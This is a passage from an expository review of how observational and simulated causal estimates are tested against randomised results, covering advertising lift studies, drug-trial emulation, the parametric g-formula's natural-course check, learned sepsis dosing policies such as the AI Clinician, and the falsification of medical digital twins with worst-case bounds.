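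The gap arises because heavy internet users see more ads and also buy more online, and because Facebook's system aims ads at likely buyers. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) tested whether adjustment could close the gap in 15 US campaigns from 2015, each with 2 million to 140 million users. They ignored the control group, used several methods to adjust for differences between exposed and unexposed users in the test group, and compared the results with the experiment. In half of the campaigns, the estimated lift was off by a factor of three across all the methods. Most errors were overestimates.

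They also worked out how strong a missing variable would have to be to explain the errors. For some campaigns, that variable would need more explanatory power than all the recorded variables together.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, then repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and over 5,000 features of users and campaigns. Many experiments tracked several outcomes, which gave 1,673 comparisons. One method sorted users into 100 bands by propensity score. The other, double machine learning, was a doubly robust estimator that used neural networks for both of its models and fitted them on separate parts of the data. The median lifts were:

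| Outcome | Experiment | Propensity score | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

Double machine learning estimates differed significantly from the experimental results in 75% of the comparisons, and propensity score estimates did in 89%. Double machine learning removed at least half of the raw comparison's error in most cases but increased the error in nearly a fifth of them. Its median error for purchases was 57 percentage points.

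The errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before. They were also smaller when few people would have bought without the ad. Gordon and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how well the outcome model predicted purchases by held-out users and how accurate the estimate of the ad's effect was, though one would expect better predictions to give better estimates.

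Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Who sees an ad depends partly on chance, through when people log in, whether the advertiser's daily budget has run out and how far down the page they scroll. There is therefore probably enough overlap between users who see the ad and similar users who don't. But the log doesn't contain the information needed to work out the probability that a given user sees a given ad. That would require details of every auction, including whether the ad took part, won and appeared on the screen. Storing all this for billions of auctions a day would be very expensive, and the researchers doubt that a company could justify it when it can run an experiment.

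### Drug trials rebuilt from insurance records

Results from medicine are more encouraging. In a trial emulation, researchers write down the rules of a randomised trial and apply them to patients in existing records, as if those patients had enrolled. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* describes RCT-DUPLICATE, which did this for 32 drug trials using up to three US insurance databases. Wang and colleagues published the main results in 2023. The correlation between the emulated and randomised results was 0.82 overall, 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design researchers could copy closely with the insurance data, and 0.53 for the other 16.

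The split suggests that much of the disagreement came from asking a slightly different question, for instance about patients who take their medicine less regularly than trial volunteers do. But Wang and colleagues made the split after seeing the results, and a high correlation doesn't rule out an error that is the same in every trial. The project also chose trials whose outcomes, treatments and entry rules looked measurable in the databases. Some of the trials compared two active drugs. Patients on either drug have an illness that a doctor decided to treat, so they are probably more alike than people who did and didn't see an advert.

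*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a systematic review, collected 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies. Of these pairs, 93% were about drugs, so the evidence bears mainly on one kind of treatment. The reviewers also excluded 446 papers at the final stage of screening because the trial being emulated was hypothetical, so there was no randomised result to compare with.

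### Testing an estimate before extending it

Researchers often turn to observational data because a trial left some people out. Hussain, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation*, give the example of carfilzomib, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. A 2015 trial tested it in patients who had relapsed. Newly diagnosed patients appeared only in observational data, and different analyses of the same data reached conflicting conclusions about them. Hussain and colleagues propose to test each analysis on the relapsed patients first, where the trial gives the answer. Their procedure takes several observational estimates, from different datasets or different methods, and runs as follows:

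1. For each subgroup that the trial covers, take the difference between the observational estimate and the trial's, and divide it by the standard error of that difference.
2. Reject an observational estimate if this ratio is too large in any subgroup, with a stricter limit when there are more subgroups to test.
3. For each subgroup outside the trial, compute a confidence interval from every estimate that survived.
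4. Report the range from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit.

The range is deliberately wide because an estimate can pass the test and still be wrong. With enough data, a 95% range contains the true effect at least 95% of the time, provided mainly that at least one of the estimates is right for every subgroup, including those the trial left out. The trial can rule out estimates that fail this condition but can't confirm that any estimate meets it.

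Hussain and colleagues describe a case where an estimate agrees with the trial but is wrong for people the trial left out. Suppose a trial covers only patients under 65 and finds no effect. In ordinary practice, doctors treat patients under 65 more or less at random, but among older patients they mostly treat the mild cases, as in the earlier confounding example. An estimate that ignores severity agrees with the trial for the younger patients. For the older ones, it would show recovery rates of 68% with treatment and 32% without, even though the treatment does nothing. An estimate that adjusts for severity would also agree with the trial, and it would be right for both groups. The reported range will include the truth if this adjusted estimate is among the candidates, but nobody can calculate it if severity wasn't recorded.

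The test can also reject a good estimate. If the trial's volunteers differ from ordinary patients in some unrecorded way that changes how well the drug works, the two results will disagree even when the observational data are free of confounding. Small studies also make the test easy for a biased estimate to pass. If the bias equals the standard error of the difference, the estimate would fail a single test at the 5% level only about 17% of the time.

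Hussain and colleagues tried the procedure on the Women's Health Initiative, which ran a randomised trial of hormone therapy alongside an observational study of similar women. They hid the trial results for some subgroups, used the rest to test the observational estimates, and compared the range the procedure reported with the hidden results. Because the observational study already agreed fairly well with the trial, they also created versions of it with added selection bias for the procedure to reject. The procedure kept the version without added bias in 99% of 1,184 tests.

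The reported range contained the trial's estimate for the hidden subgroup 45% of the time. Those estimates are noisy, and even an analyst who knew which version was sound would have managed 44%, with ranges only slightly narrower. Ranges from a standard meta-analysis, which averages all the versions, did so 3% of the time. The experiment favoured the method in one important respect, because the list always included a version known to be sound. With the carfilzomib data, nobody could be sure that any version was sound.

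## Health cohorts: simulating the care people actually received

Most of the estimates above concern a single decision, such as entering a training programme or seeing an advert, but medical questions often concern treatment over many years. Researchers might want to know how many strokes a town would have avoided if everyone had kept their blood pressure below 140 for 15 years, but a trial that long may never happen.

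Ordinary regression can go wrong here even when the records contain every relevant factor. Doctors prescribe pills to patients with high blood pressure, and the pills lower the reading at the next visit. Adjusting for these later readings removes part of the pills' benefit from the estimate. Leaving them out makes the pills look less useful than they are, because later prescriptions go to the patients whose pressure is still high.

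### The parametric g-formula

Robins's 1986 method, the g-formula, avoids this problem by following events in order. It is the simulation formula from the start, with a person's whole recorded history in place of the current state. In the "parametric" version, regression models supply each term. The method runs as follows in the software that McGrath, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe in *gfoRmula*:

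1. Fit a regression for each risk factor that changes over time, using the person's earlier history as predictors. Do the same for treatment and for the outcome in each period.
2. Draw a starting person at random from the cohort.
3. Move forward one period at a time, drawing new values of the risk factors and treatment from the fitted models.
4. Wherever the rule being studied calls for a different treatment, override the drawn value. Later draws then depend on the new value.
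5. Work out the person's risk of the outcome from the simulated history, and average over thousands of simulated people.

To get a margin of error, the analyst repeats all five steps on several hundred resampled versions of the cohort.

### The natural-course check

The deployed policy here is the mix of decisions that doctors and patients made. Nobody recorded its probabilities, so the analyst must estimate them with the treatment model in step 1. Skipping the override in step 4 then simulates the care people actually received, which epidemiologists call the natural course. If the models are right, the simulated risk should be close to the observed risk.

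*Using Longitudinal Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Complex Settings with Dynamic Interventions* (2018) calls it "a standard procedure" to report how observed outcomes compare with those simulated under the natural course, meaning the care people actually received. This takes almost no extra work, because the software of McGrath and colleagues simulates the natural course by default. In one of their example datasets, with 2,500 people, the observed risk was 0.506 and the simulated risk was 0.505. They say the match "supports (but does not guarantee)" that the models have no gross errors. The estimated risk was 0.234 if everyone always received treatment and 0.731 if nobody did. The main argument for the check is that after a bad mismatch, the analyst would have known to distrust these two estimates before anyone read them.

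This test is also more demanding than comparing a single regression with its own training data, where the averages match by construction. After the first period, the models run on simulated histories, so errors can compound. If blood pressure levels off with age but the model predicts a straight-line rise, the simulated pressures will drift further from the observed ones at each visit.

### Blood pressure, stroke and dementia

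Rojas-Saunero, Hilal and colleagues (2020), in *Hypothetical blood-pressure-lowering interventions and risk of stroke and dementia*, applied the method to the Rotterdam Study, which has followed residents of one Rotterdam district since the early 1990s. They included 4,930 people aged 55 to 80 with no history of stroke or dementia. Their average systolic blood pressure was 137 mmHg, and 24% smoked. Researchers examined the participants at up to four visits and tracked strokes, dementia and deaths through medical records for up to 15 years.

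The models covered blood pressure, cholesterol, weight, smoking, drinking, medication and new illnesses, among other things. For each rule, the team simulated 10,000 people and used 500 resampled cohorts for the margins of error. These are some of the results:

| Rule | Share of people overridden at least once | 15-year stroke risk | 15-year dementia risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | – | 10.3% | 8.9% |
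| Natural course (simulated) | 0% | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| Keep pressure below 120 | 98% | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| Keep pressure below 140 | 83% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Cut pressure by 20% whenever above 140 | 83% | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| Quit smoking | 26% | 9.6% | 9.3% |
| Quit smoking and cut pressure by 20% whenever above 140 | 88% | 8.5% | 9.6% |

The last rule reduced the risk of stroke by 17%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 29%. None of the rules clearly changed the risk of dementia in the whole cohort. Rojas-Saunero and colleagues point out that the rules may also prevent deaths, which would give people more time to develop dementia.

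The simulated natural course matched the observed risk of stroke to one decimal place but overestimated the risk of dementia by 0.3 points. That error is at least as large as six of the nine effects on dementia that the team estimated. It may not matter much, because each effect is the difference between two simulations and an error common to both cancels out, but the check can't show whether this error is common to both.

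The share of people whose readings the simulation changed gives a rough idea of how far each rule is from the care people received. To keep everyone's blood pressure below 120, the simulation had to change the readings of nearly everyone at some point. Few people in the records can have stayed below 120 throughout, so the estimate relies heavily on the fitted curves. The natural course simulation changes no readings, and it would match the records just as well if those curves were wrong for people whose pressure had been low for years.

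The check also can't show whether the method of lowering blood pressure matters. The rules don't specify pills, diet or exercise, and the team assumes that all of them have the same effect on stroke. The team also had no data on frailty, blood glucose or the type of blood pressure drug. They write that the agreement "supports but does not prove" their models. They cite outside evidence from a meta-analysis of randomised trials, in which lowering pressure by 10 points cut strokes by 27%. That is much more than the roughly 10% in Rotterdam, but the trial patients were at higher risk.

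### When the outcome matches and the rest does not

A simulation can closely match the observed outcome and still have large errors in other variables. *Hypothetical Interventions for Falls Among Older Adults* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) used three waves of a Chinese survey to estimate how various changes would affect the four-year risk of falling. The simulated natural course gave a risk of 22.2%, against an observed 23.6%. But the simulated risk factors drifted from their observed values. For chronic illness, the error grew from 2% in 2011 to 9% in 2013 and 28% in 2015. For difficulty with daily activities, such as dressing and bathing, it had reached 34.5% by 2015.

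Ren and colleagues nevertheless judged that the model had performed well. Removing all difficulty with daily activities had the largest estimated benefit of any single change, a 21% reduction in falls. But this difficulty was also the factor with the largest simulation error, at 0.26 on the survey's measure in the simulated population against 0.20 in the real one. The simulated intervention therefore removed more difficulty than people really had, which probably exaggerated the benefit.

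Lu, Picciotto and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating natural course performance in parametric g-formula*, studied how much this matters. They followed 9,288 workers at a Detroit car plant and estimated how a limit on exposure to metalworking fluids would affect deaths from cardiovascular disease. They ran the analysis with 20 sets of models that used the same variables in the same order but different formulas. In 17 sets, the simulated deaths closely matched the observed ones.

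The estimated effects varied much more. Across all 20 sets, the risk with the limit ranged from 0.92 to 1.04 times the risk without it, so the limit appeared to reduce deaths in some sets and increase them in others. The sets that reproduced every variable well over the whole follow-up gave much closer ratios, between 0.96 and 0.98 at age 60. However, the true effect is unknown, and models fitted to the same records can produce similar estimates that share an error.

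In one of the worst sets, simulated deaths were about right but simulated exposure was far too low. This can happen if the fitted effect of exposure on deaths is small, because errors in exposure then hardly change the number of deaths. The exposure error still matters when estimating the effect of a limit on exposure, because too few simulated workers exceed the limit and it rarely changes their exposure. The error would matter less for a rule that set everyone's exposure to zero, since the rule would replace all the badly simulated values.

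Lu and colleagues call a good match "a necessary but insufficient condition" for the models to be right, and recommend comparing every variable at every time. Of the 86 published studies they reviewed, 73% compared the outcome but only 29% did the full comparison. They also recommend choosing models by how well they reproduce the natural course, which would make it harder to try many models and report the one with the largest effect. The set of models with the largest apparent benefit, a ratio of 0.92, had simulated exposure only moderately well. The set with the best total on a standard statistical score for choosing models had the worst simulation overall, so the score was no substitute for checking the simulation.

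There is still no agreed threshold for a good match. Lu and colleagues judged their own match by eye and suggest that a numerical measure should use held-out data. Otherwise, an analyst who keeps adjusting models until the curves match may be fitting the noise in one cohort.

### When people drop out

Many cohorts lose people during follow-up, which can make a correct simulation look wrong. Suppose half of a cohort of 1,000 people are frail, and in the second year 20% of the frail people and 4% of the others would die. That makes 120 deaths, or 12%. But half of the frail people leave the study after the first year. Among the 750 people who remain, 50 frail people and 20 others die, or 9.3%. A simulation that keeps everyone in the study correctly gives 12%, but appears to be 2.7 percentage points too high.

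Chiu, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Model Specification When Using the Parametric G-Formula*, describe two ways to make a fair comparison. The first uses the g-formula to estimate the risk with dropout left as it was, and compares this with the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the usual survival estimate from the records. In the example, both would be 9.3%. The second leaves the simulation at 12% and reweights the records. Frail people had a 50% chance of staying, so each one who stayed counts twice, and the weighted risk is (2 × 50 + 20)/1,000, or 12%.

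If nobody had recorded frailty, neither comparison would reveal the problem. The models would learn a second-year risk of 9.3% from the people who stayed and apply it to everyone. The reweighted records would also give 9.3%, because the analyst would have no reason to give frail people more weight. The check would pass even though the true risk is 12%.

### False effects that pass

A treatment can also appear to work because healthier people receive it. Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario*, simulated what would have happened to 709 men with prostate cancer in Turin if none had had their prostate removed. About 43% had the operation within six months of diagnosis. Within five years, 11.7% of the men in the records died of causes other than prostate cancer, compared with 14.9% in the simulated cohort without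 surgery.

The increase arises because, in the fitted model, men who had surgery died of other causes at 0.39 times the rate of men who didn't. Removing the prostate seems unlikely to prevent so many deaths from, say, heart disease. More likely, surgeons operated on healthier men, and the recorded illnesses captured only part of the difference. The comparison works like a negative control. A natural-course check wouldn't raise the same suspicion, because the simulation would give roughly the observed 11.7% whether surgery prevented those deaths or surgeons avoided operating on the men most likely to die.

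False effects can arise even without confounding. McGrath, Young and Hernán (2021), in *Revisiting the g-null paradox*, explain a result of Robins and Wasserman. A patient receives a first dose a₁ of a drug, may or may not develop a symptom s, receives a second dose a₂, and then has an outcome y. The drug affects the symptom but has no effect on the outcome. The symptom still predicts the outcome, because an unrecorded weakness causes both. Suppose the analyst uses a straight-line model for the outcome and a logistic model for the symptom, both standard choices:

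predicted y = θ₀ + θ₁s + θ₂a₂ + θ₃a₁

probability of the symptom = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁a₁))

Putting the second into the first gives the simulated average outcome for any pair of doses:

θ₀ + θ₂a₂ + θ₃a₁ + θ₁ / (1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁a₁))

Since the drug doesn't affect the outcome, this expression should have the same value for every dose. But its last term is an S-shaped curve in a₁, which the straight line θ₃a₁ can't cancel at every dose. The curve would disappear only if θ₁ or β₁ were zero, and neither is, because the symptom predicts the outcome and the drug affects the symptom. With enough data, the analyst will therefore conclude that the drug affects the outcome, even though it doesn't.

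The natural-course check can miss this error completely, because every variable's simulated average can match its observed average, apart from simulation noise. The logistic model reproduces the share of patients with the symptom, and the model for the second dose reproduces the average second dose if it is also a straight line. The outcome model is a straight line fitted by least squares, so its average prediction depends only on that share and the average first and second doses, and it equals the observed average outcome.

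More flexible models reduce the error but may not remove it. McGrath and colleagues simulated studies of 10,000 people in which the drug had no effect on an outcome that averaged 500. With ten follow-up times and the simplest models, a dose of 150 appeared to raise the outcome by about 50 compared with a dose of 50, and none of the 95% intervals included the true value of zero. With the most flexible models, the average error was −13.5, and 73% of the intervals included zero.

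### Two drug trials reanalysed

Researchers also use the g-formula on randomised trials when patients don't keep to their assigned treatment. The ALTA-1L trial compared two lung cancer drugs, brigatinib and crizotinib, in 275 patients. Of the 138 assigned to crizotinib, 65 switched to brigatinib after their cancer progressed, which may have hidden part of brigatinib's advantage. *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* (Al Tawil, McGrath and colleagues, 2024) estimated what would have happened if nobody had switched.

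They used the g-formula and a form of importance weighting, in which patients who stayed on crizotinib count for more if they resemble those who switched. With their fullest models for switching, weighting gave an estimated cumulative hazard of death on brigatinib of 0.69 times that on crizotinib. This ratio fell to 0.40 when they left time to progression out of the switching model. The g-formula's estimate fell only from 0.63 to 0.62 when they left it out of the outcome model.

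The change in the weighted estimate came mostly from three patients who died and had very large weights. When the team reduced those weights to a more typical maximum, the estimate went back up to 0.68. The largest weight had risen from about 5 to 27, and the reported spread of the weights implies that the effective sample size fell from about 94% to 46% of the records. The g-formula doesn't use these weights, so a few patients can't dominate its estimate in the same way. That estimate could still be wrong despite its stability, because the g-formula's models might have smoothed out a real difference.

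Al Tawil and colleagues recommend checking the natural course and comparing the two methods. They consider a large difference between the methods alarming and a small one reassuring, though no guarantee. They also compared their estimates with the result of another trial, which was unaffected by switching. In that trial, a similar drug, alectinib, had a hazard ratio of 0.67 against crizotinib, close to most of their estimates.

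In April 2026, Hiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) reanalysed MET-PREVENT in *Applying a hypothetical strategy to the intercurrent event of non-adherence*. This trial tested whether metformin, a diabetes drug, helps frail older people without diabetes to walk faster. The original analysis found a difference of 0.001 metres per second. But only 53% of the metformin group took at least 80% of their tablets, compared with 78% of the placebo group. The new analysis asked what would have happened if everyone had. The natural-course check on its 70 patients gave these results:

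| | Observed | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No stomach or bowel problems | 42.9% | 40.7% |
| One such problem | 42.9% | 45.0% |
| Two or more | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Took at least 80% of tablets | 67.1% | 66.8% |
| Average walking speed (m/s) | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Hiu and colleagues found agreement "to an extent" and took it as support for their models. They estimated that walking speed would rise by 0.072 metres per second if everyone took metformin, with a 95% interval from −0.292 to 0.445. They considered a change of 0.1 meaningful, so they concluded that the data were compatible with meaningful benefit, meaningful harm or no effect.

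Simulated and observed walking speeds differed by about 0.02, more than a quarter of the estimated effect. The comparison also combined the metformin and placebo groups, while the effect is the difference between them. The average could still match if simulated speeds were too high with metformin and too low with placebo.

The adherence figures match the trial's records, which came from counts of returned tablets. Some patients may have thrown tablets away, and the simulation would reproduce the resulting error. Hiu and colleagues therefore ran a separate analysis based on published evidence on how often tablet counts are wrong. With severe miscounting, the estimated effect fell from 0.072 to between 0.02 and 0.03, and the interval was about twice as wide. They also had no measure of cognitive ability, which may affect both how reliably people take tablets and how fast they walk.

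## Sepsis care: learned treatment rules and a simulated patient

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors in intensive care treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and may adjust the doses many times a day. The best doses for a given patient are uncertain and practice varies widely, so researchers have tried to learn better dosing rules from hospital records.

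The best-known rule of this kind, the AI Clinician, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes the system as grouping patients into 750 states and choosing among 25 actions, each of which pairs one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. Using records divided into four-hour steps, it learns how patients in each state fared after each action and recommends the action with the best expected long-term outcome. Its developers estimated the rule's value with self-normalised importance weighting and found it higher than the clinicians'.

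Critics led by Russell Jeter asked for more evidence that the model's transition rates, the chances of moving from one state to another, fitted the data. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* with what amounts to a natural-course check. They simulated 2.5 million patients in the model under the clinicians' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records, and the average simulated stay was 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42.

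A model of this type can hardly fail that check if its rates are simple counts from the same records. Let n(s) be the number of recorded visits to state s, and n(s, s′) the number of moves from s to s′. Under the clinicians' policy, the model moves a patient from s to s′ with probability n(s, s′)/n(s). If the simulated patients start in the same states as the real ones, the expected number of visits v to each state satisfies

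v(s′) = starts in s′ + Σₛ v(s) · n(s, s′)/n(s)

Setting v equal to n solves this equation, because every recorded visit is either a start or a move from another state. Expected deaths then equal recorded deaths, and the average stay matches too, provided every record ends in death or discharge. It makes no difference whether the 750 states capture what matters about a patient. (The AI Clinician left out rarely used actions, which could account for small differences.)

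### Which patients the estimate uses

Jeter and colleagues also fitted their own model to 5,366 patients and found that a policy of never giving either drug usually scored better than the clinicians. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for this policy uses only patients who received neither drug, and that these patients were the healthiest. They argued that the same bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than the clinicians gave. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action.

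This doesn't show that the patients behind the AI Clinician's estimate were typical. If a rule picks a single action in each state, importance weighting counts a patient only if the doctors' choices matched the rule at every step. Even if doctors agreed with the rule half the time, only 1 in 8,192 patients with 13 steps would match throughout.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had already measured this for a similar rule, also with 750 states. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were co-authors. On average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero, and those patients stayed for 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. A rule that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

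The team's other estimates were no more convincing. One weighted estimator ranked never treating anyone above every other policy. The learned model valued its own rule at about 70, on a scale where the physicians' policy scored about 30 and a policy with no deaths would score about 51 at the usual length of stay. The estimate for the physicians' policy was precise only because that policy was the one deployed, so estimating its value didn't require reweighting.

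A popular shortcut for evaluating these rules also failed. Researchers had plotted mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the rule recommended, and found that mortality was lowest where the two agreed. Gottesman and colleagues got a similar curve for a rule that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Nearly any rule appears to do well on this plot because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were small compared with the largest doses doctors gave.

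Komorowski and colleagues stressed that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. Researchers were still working on basic design choices in November 2025, when *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* examined how long each time step should be.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) describes steep barriers to using such systems in practice. It tests a newer system that finds 100 similar cases in past records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. Self-normalised importance weighting on 6,928 patients gave the system's advice an estimated score 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' decisions (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61), on a scale that combines survival with changes in organ failure.

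The advantage disappeared in most groups of complex cases. For example, where the plausible treatments differed widely, the estimate was 1.43 points below the clinicians', although the interval included zero. Sivaraman and colleagues then asked five sepsis experts to rate every possible treatment for six complex patients, and 228 physicians to choose among them. Always following the system would have produced a top-rated choice in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians without its advice made a top-rated choice in 47.1%, and those who saw its recommendation did so in 56.3%, though the difference between the two groups of physicians could be due to chance. Expert ratings are only a stand-in for survival, but they don't depend on which patients matched the rule.

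### A worse policy that looked better

Hospital records can't be used to check an estimate by running the candidate policy, because the patients have already been treated. For *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) therefore built a sepsis simulator, where they could find out how well a candidate actually performs. Each simulated patient has four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. Doctors can give antibiotics, vasopressors or mechanical ventilation. A patient goes home, for a reward of +1, once all four signs are normal and all treatment has stopped, and dies, for a reward of −1, if three signs are abnormal. One in five patients has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

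The simulated doctors saw each patient's full state and followed the best possible policy, except that they took a random alternative 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 simulated patients, deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, and learned a model and a candidate policy from the remaining data. The candidate was bound to do worse than the doctors because it had less information and was learned from limited data.

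The candidate policy scored above the doctors under both importance weighting and the learned model, but it did much worse when Oberst and Sontag ran it in the full simulator. The two estimates agreed because they were based on the same incomplete records.

To find the fault, they used the learned model to simulate, from each patient's recorded history, five versions of what would have happened under the candidate policy. Averaged over all patients, these counterfactual trajectories were as optimistic as the model's predictions, but they showed where the optimism came from. About 10% of patients had died according to the record but, according to the model, would usually have been sent home under the candidate policy.

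One such patient had dangerously low glucose at several points. The candidate would have stopped all treatment anyway, and the model predicted a quick discharge. In the records, stopping treatment when the other three signs were normal had usually led to discharge, because glucose was usually normal too and the doctors could see when it wasn't. From this pattern, the model had learned that stopping treatment leads to discharge. A physician who read the simulated trajectory alongside the patient's full chart could spot the mistake.

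### What a counterfactual trajectory assumes

A counterfactual trajectory is meant to keep the patient's luck fixed and change only the treatment. The records can't establish how luck carries over, even if they reveal the exact probability of every outcome under every treatment. Oberst and Sontag illustrate this with four possible next states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
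| Probability under the actual treatment | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Probability under the alternative | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose a patient went to state 2, and that a random number between 0 and 1 determined this outcome. In one model, each state has a slice of that range, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. The patient's number must then lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and under the alternative treatment a number in that range leads to state 3. In another model, the slices are in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, and the same number leads to state 4. Both models match the probabilities in the table, so no data could show which is right.

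Oberst and Sontag rule out some of these answers by assumption. A patient who went to state i can end up in state j instead only if the alternative treatment multiplies the probability of j by more than it multiplies the probability of i. In the example, the multipliers are 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so the patient may stay in state 2 or move to state 4, but can't move to state 3. To generate trajectories that obey this condition, they give each state j a random bonus gⱼ from a Gumbel distribution and choose the state with the largest

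log pⱼ + gⱼ

The bonuses stay fixed when the treatment, and therefore pⱼ, changes. This convention is reasonable, but it is an assumption. The reading also worked only because the missing factor, glucose, was in the chart, though not in the model. If nobody had measured it, the reviewer would have had no abnormal value to notice.

### Why records can't certify a simulator

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, ask what hospital records can establish about a simulator in general. A digital twin, in their sense, is a program that takes a patient's starting condition and a series of treatments and produces a possible future. They call a twin interventionally correct if, for essentially every starting condition x₀ and every series of actions a = (a₁, …, a_T),

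distribution of simulated futures given x₀ and a = distribution of real futures given x₀ if everyone received a

A correct twin must give the right probabilities for the possible outcomes, but it need not predict what happens to any one patient. It would also give the right value for any policy that chooses treatments based on the recorded history.

The non-certification theorem concerns any series of actions that some patients didn't receive. Even infinitely many records don't determine what would have happened if everyone had received that series, unless the analyst adds assumptions.

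The proof constructs a second world with the same records. It leaves every patient who received the series unchanged. For those who received something else, it changes what would have happened to them under the series, for example by giving all of them the same heart rate at some hour. Nobody observed those outcomes, so the records stay the same, but the distribution of outcomes under the series changes. A twin can be correct in at most one of the two worlds, and nobody can tell the worlds apart from the records, as with the two hospitals that had identical logs.

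The theorem does not apply if we assume no hidden confounding, as when treatment is randomised. Cornish and colleagues prove that this assumption holds if the recorded facts and the treatment fully determine what happens next, which might be plausible for some machines but hardly for patients.

### Worst-case bounds

Records can still prove a simulator wrong. The economist Charles Manski showed in 1990 how to limit an unknown average without assuming anything about why people received the treatment they did. Let Y(a) be the outcome a person would have under treatment a, and suppose it must lie between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. Write A for the treatment the person actually received. Splitting the population by treatment gives

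E[Y(a)] = P(A = a) · E[Y | A = a] + P(A ≠ a) · E[Y(a) | A ≠ a]

The records supply everything except the last average, which must lie between L and U. Putting in those two extremes gives the bounds:

P(A = a) · E[Y | A = a] + P(A ≠ a) · L ≤ E[Y(a)] ≤ P(A = a) · E[Y | A = a] + P(A ≠ a) · U

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with mild or severe illness, 500 received the treatment and 340 of them recovered. Treating everyone would give a recovery rate between 34%, if none of the other 500 would have recovered with treatment, and 84%, if all of them would have. The true rate of 50% and the misleading estimate of 68% both lie inside this range. A simulator that predicted 90% would certainly be wrong, because 90% is above the highest possible rate.

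The width of the range is (U − L) · P(A ≠ a), so the bounds are wide for treatments that few people received. Over several hours, hardly anyone receives any particular series of doses, so the range covers nearly the whole interval from L to U.

Cornish and colleagues narrow it by looking at patients who follow a particular course, such as those whose blood pressure stays low. The difficulty is that once a patient's treatment departs from the series being tested, nobody knows what course they would have followed on it. Their solution is to check each patient only up to that point:

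1. For each patient, find the last hour N up to which their treatment agreed with the series.
2. Keep the patient if their recorded condition fits the chosen course up to hour N.
3. If the patient received the whole series, use their actual outcome.
4. Otherwise, use L for the lower bound and U for the upper bound, and average over everyone kept.

Step 2 keeps everyone who might belong to the group, including some who wouldn't have stayed in it. That is safe because the extra people enter only at the worst-case values, which can widen the range but never make it wrongly narrow. As a share of U − L, the width is

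1 − P(received the whole series | kept in step 2)

Suppose 100 patients have low blood pressure, and the treatment series is fluids in each of the next two hours. Sixty receive fluids in the first hour. Pressure stays low in 40 of them, and 30 of those 40 receive fluids again. The other 20, whose pressure recovered, drop out of the group, but two of them also receive fluids in the second hour.

For patients whose pressure is still low after the first hour, the method keeps 80 people: the 40 known cases and the 40 who didn't receive fluids in the first hour. Thirty of the 80 received the whole series, so the new bounds span 62.5% of the possible range. Manski's original bounds for all 100 patients would span 68%, because 32 of the 100 received the whole series. If pressure was normal by the end of the second hour in 24 of the 30, the new bounds run from 24/80, or 30%, to (24 + 50)/80, or 92.5%.

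The gain can be much larger when doctors nearly always respond to a particular course of illness in the same way. Cornish and colleagues prove that no method can give tighter bounds without further assumptions. They also show that when readings are continuous, bounds for patients with one exact reading, rather than a range, are generally useless.

### Testing the Pulse simulator

The researchers applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. The comparison data covered the first four hours in intensive care for 11,677 sepsis patients at a Boston hospital. The researchers set aside 583 of these records to choose what to test and used the other 11,094 for the tests. They started the Pulse simulations from real patients' characteristics and applied sequences of hourly fluid and vasopressor doses, producing 26,115 simulated trajectories.

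For each of 14 measurements, they formed groups by sex, age and whether the measurement was above or below its median, hour by hour. Each combination of group, hour and treatment series gave two hypotheses, one that Pulse's average was at least the lower bound and one that it was at most the upper bound. To keep the bounds finite, they replaced extreme readings with the 20th or 80th percentile of similar readings in the set-aside records. They rejected a hypothesis only if the gap was too large to attribute to chance, and they limited the probability of any false rejection among the 1,442 hypotheses to 5%.

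They rejected 85 hypotheses, which involved nine of the 14 measurements:

| Measurement | Rejections with the new bounds | Rejections with Manski's original bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in blood | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
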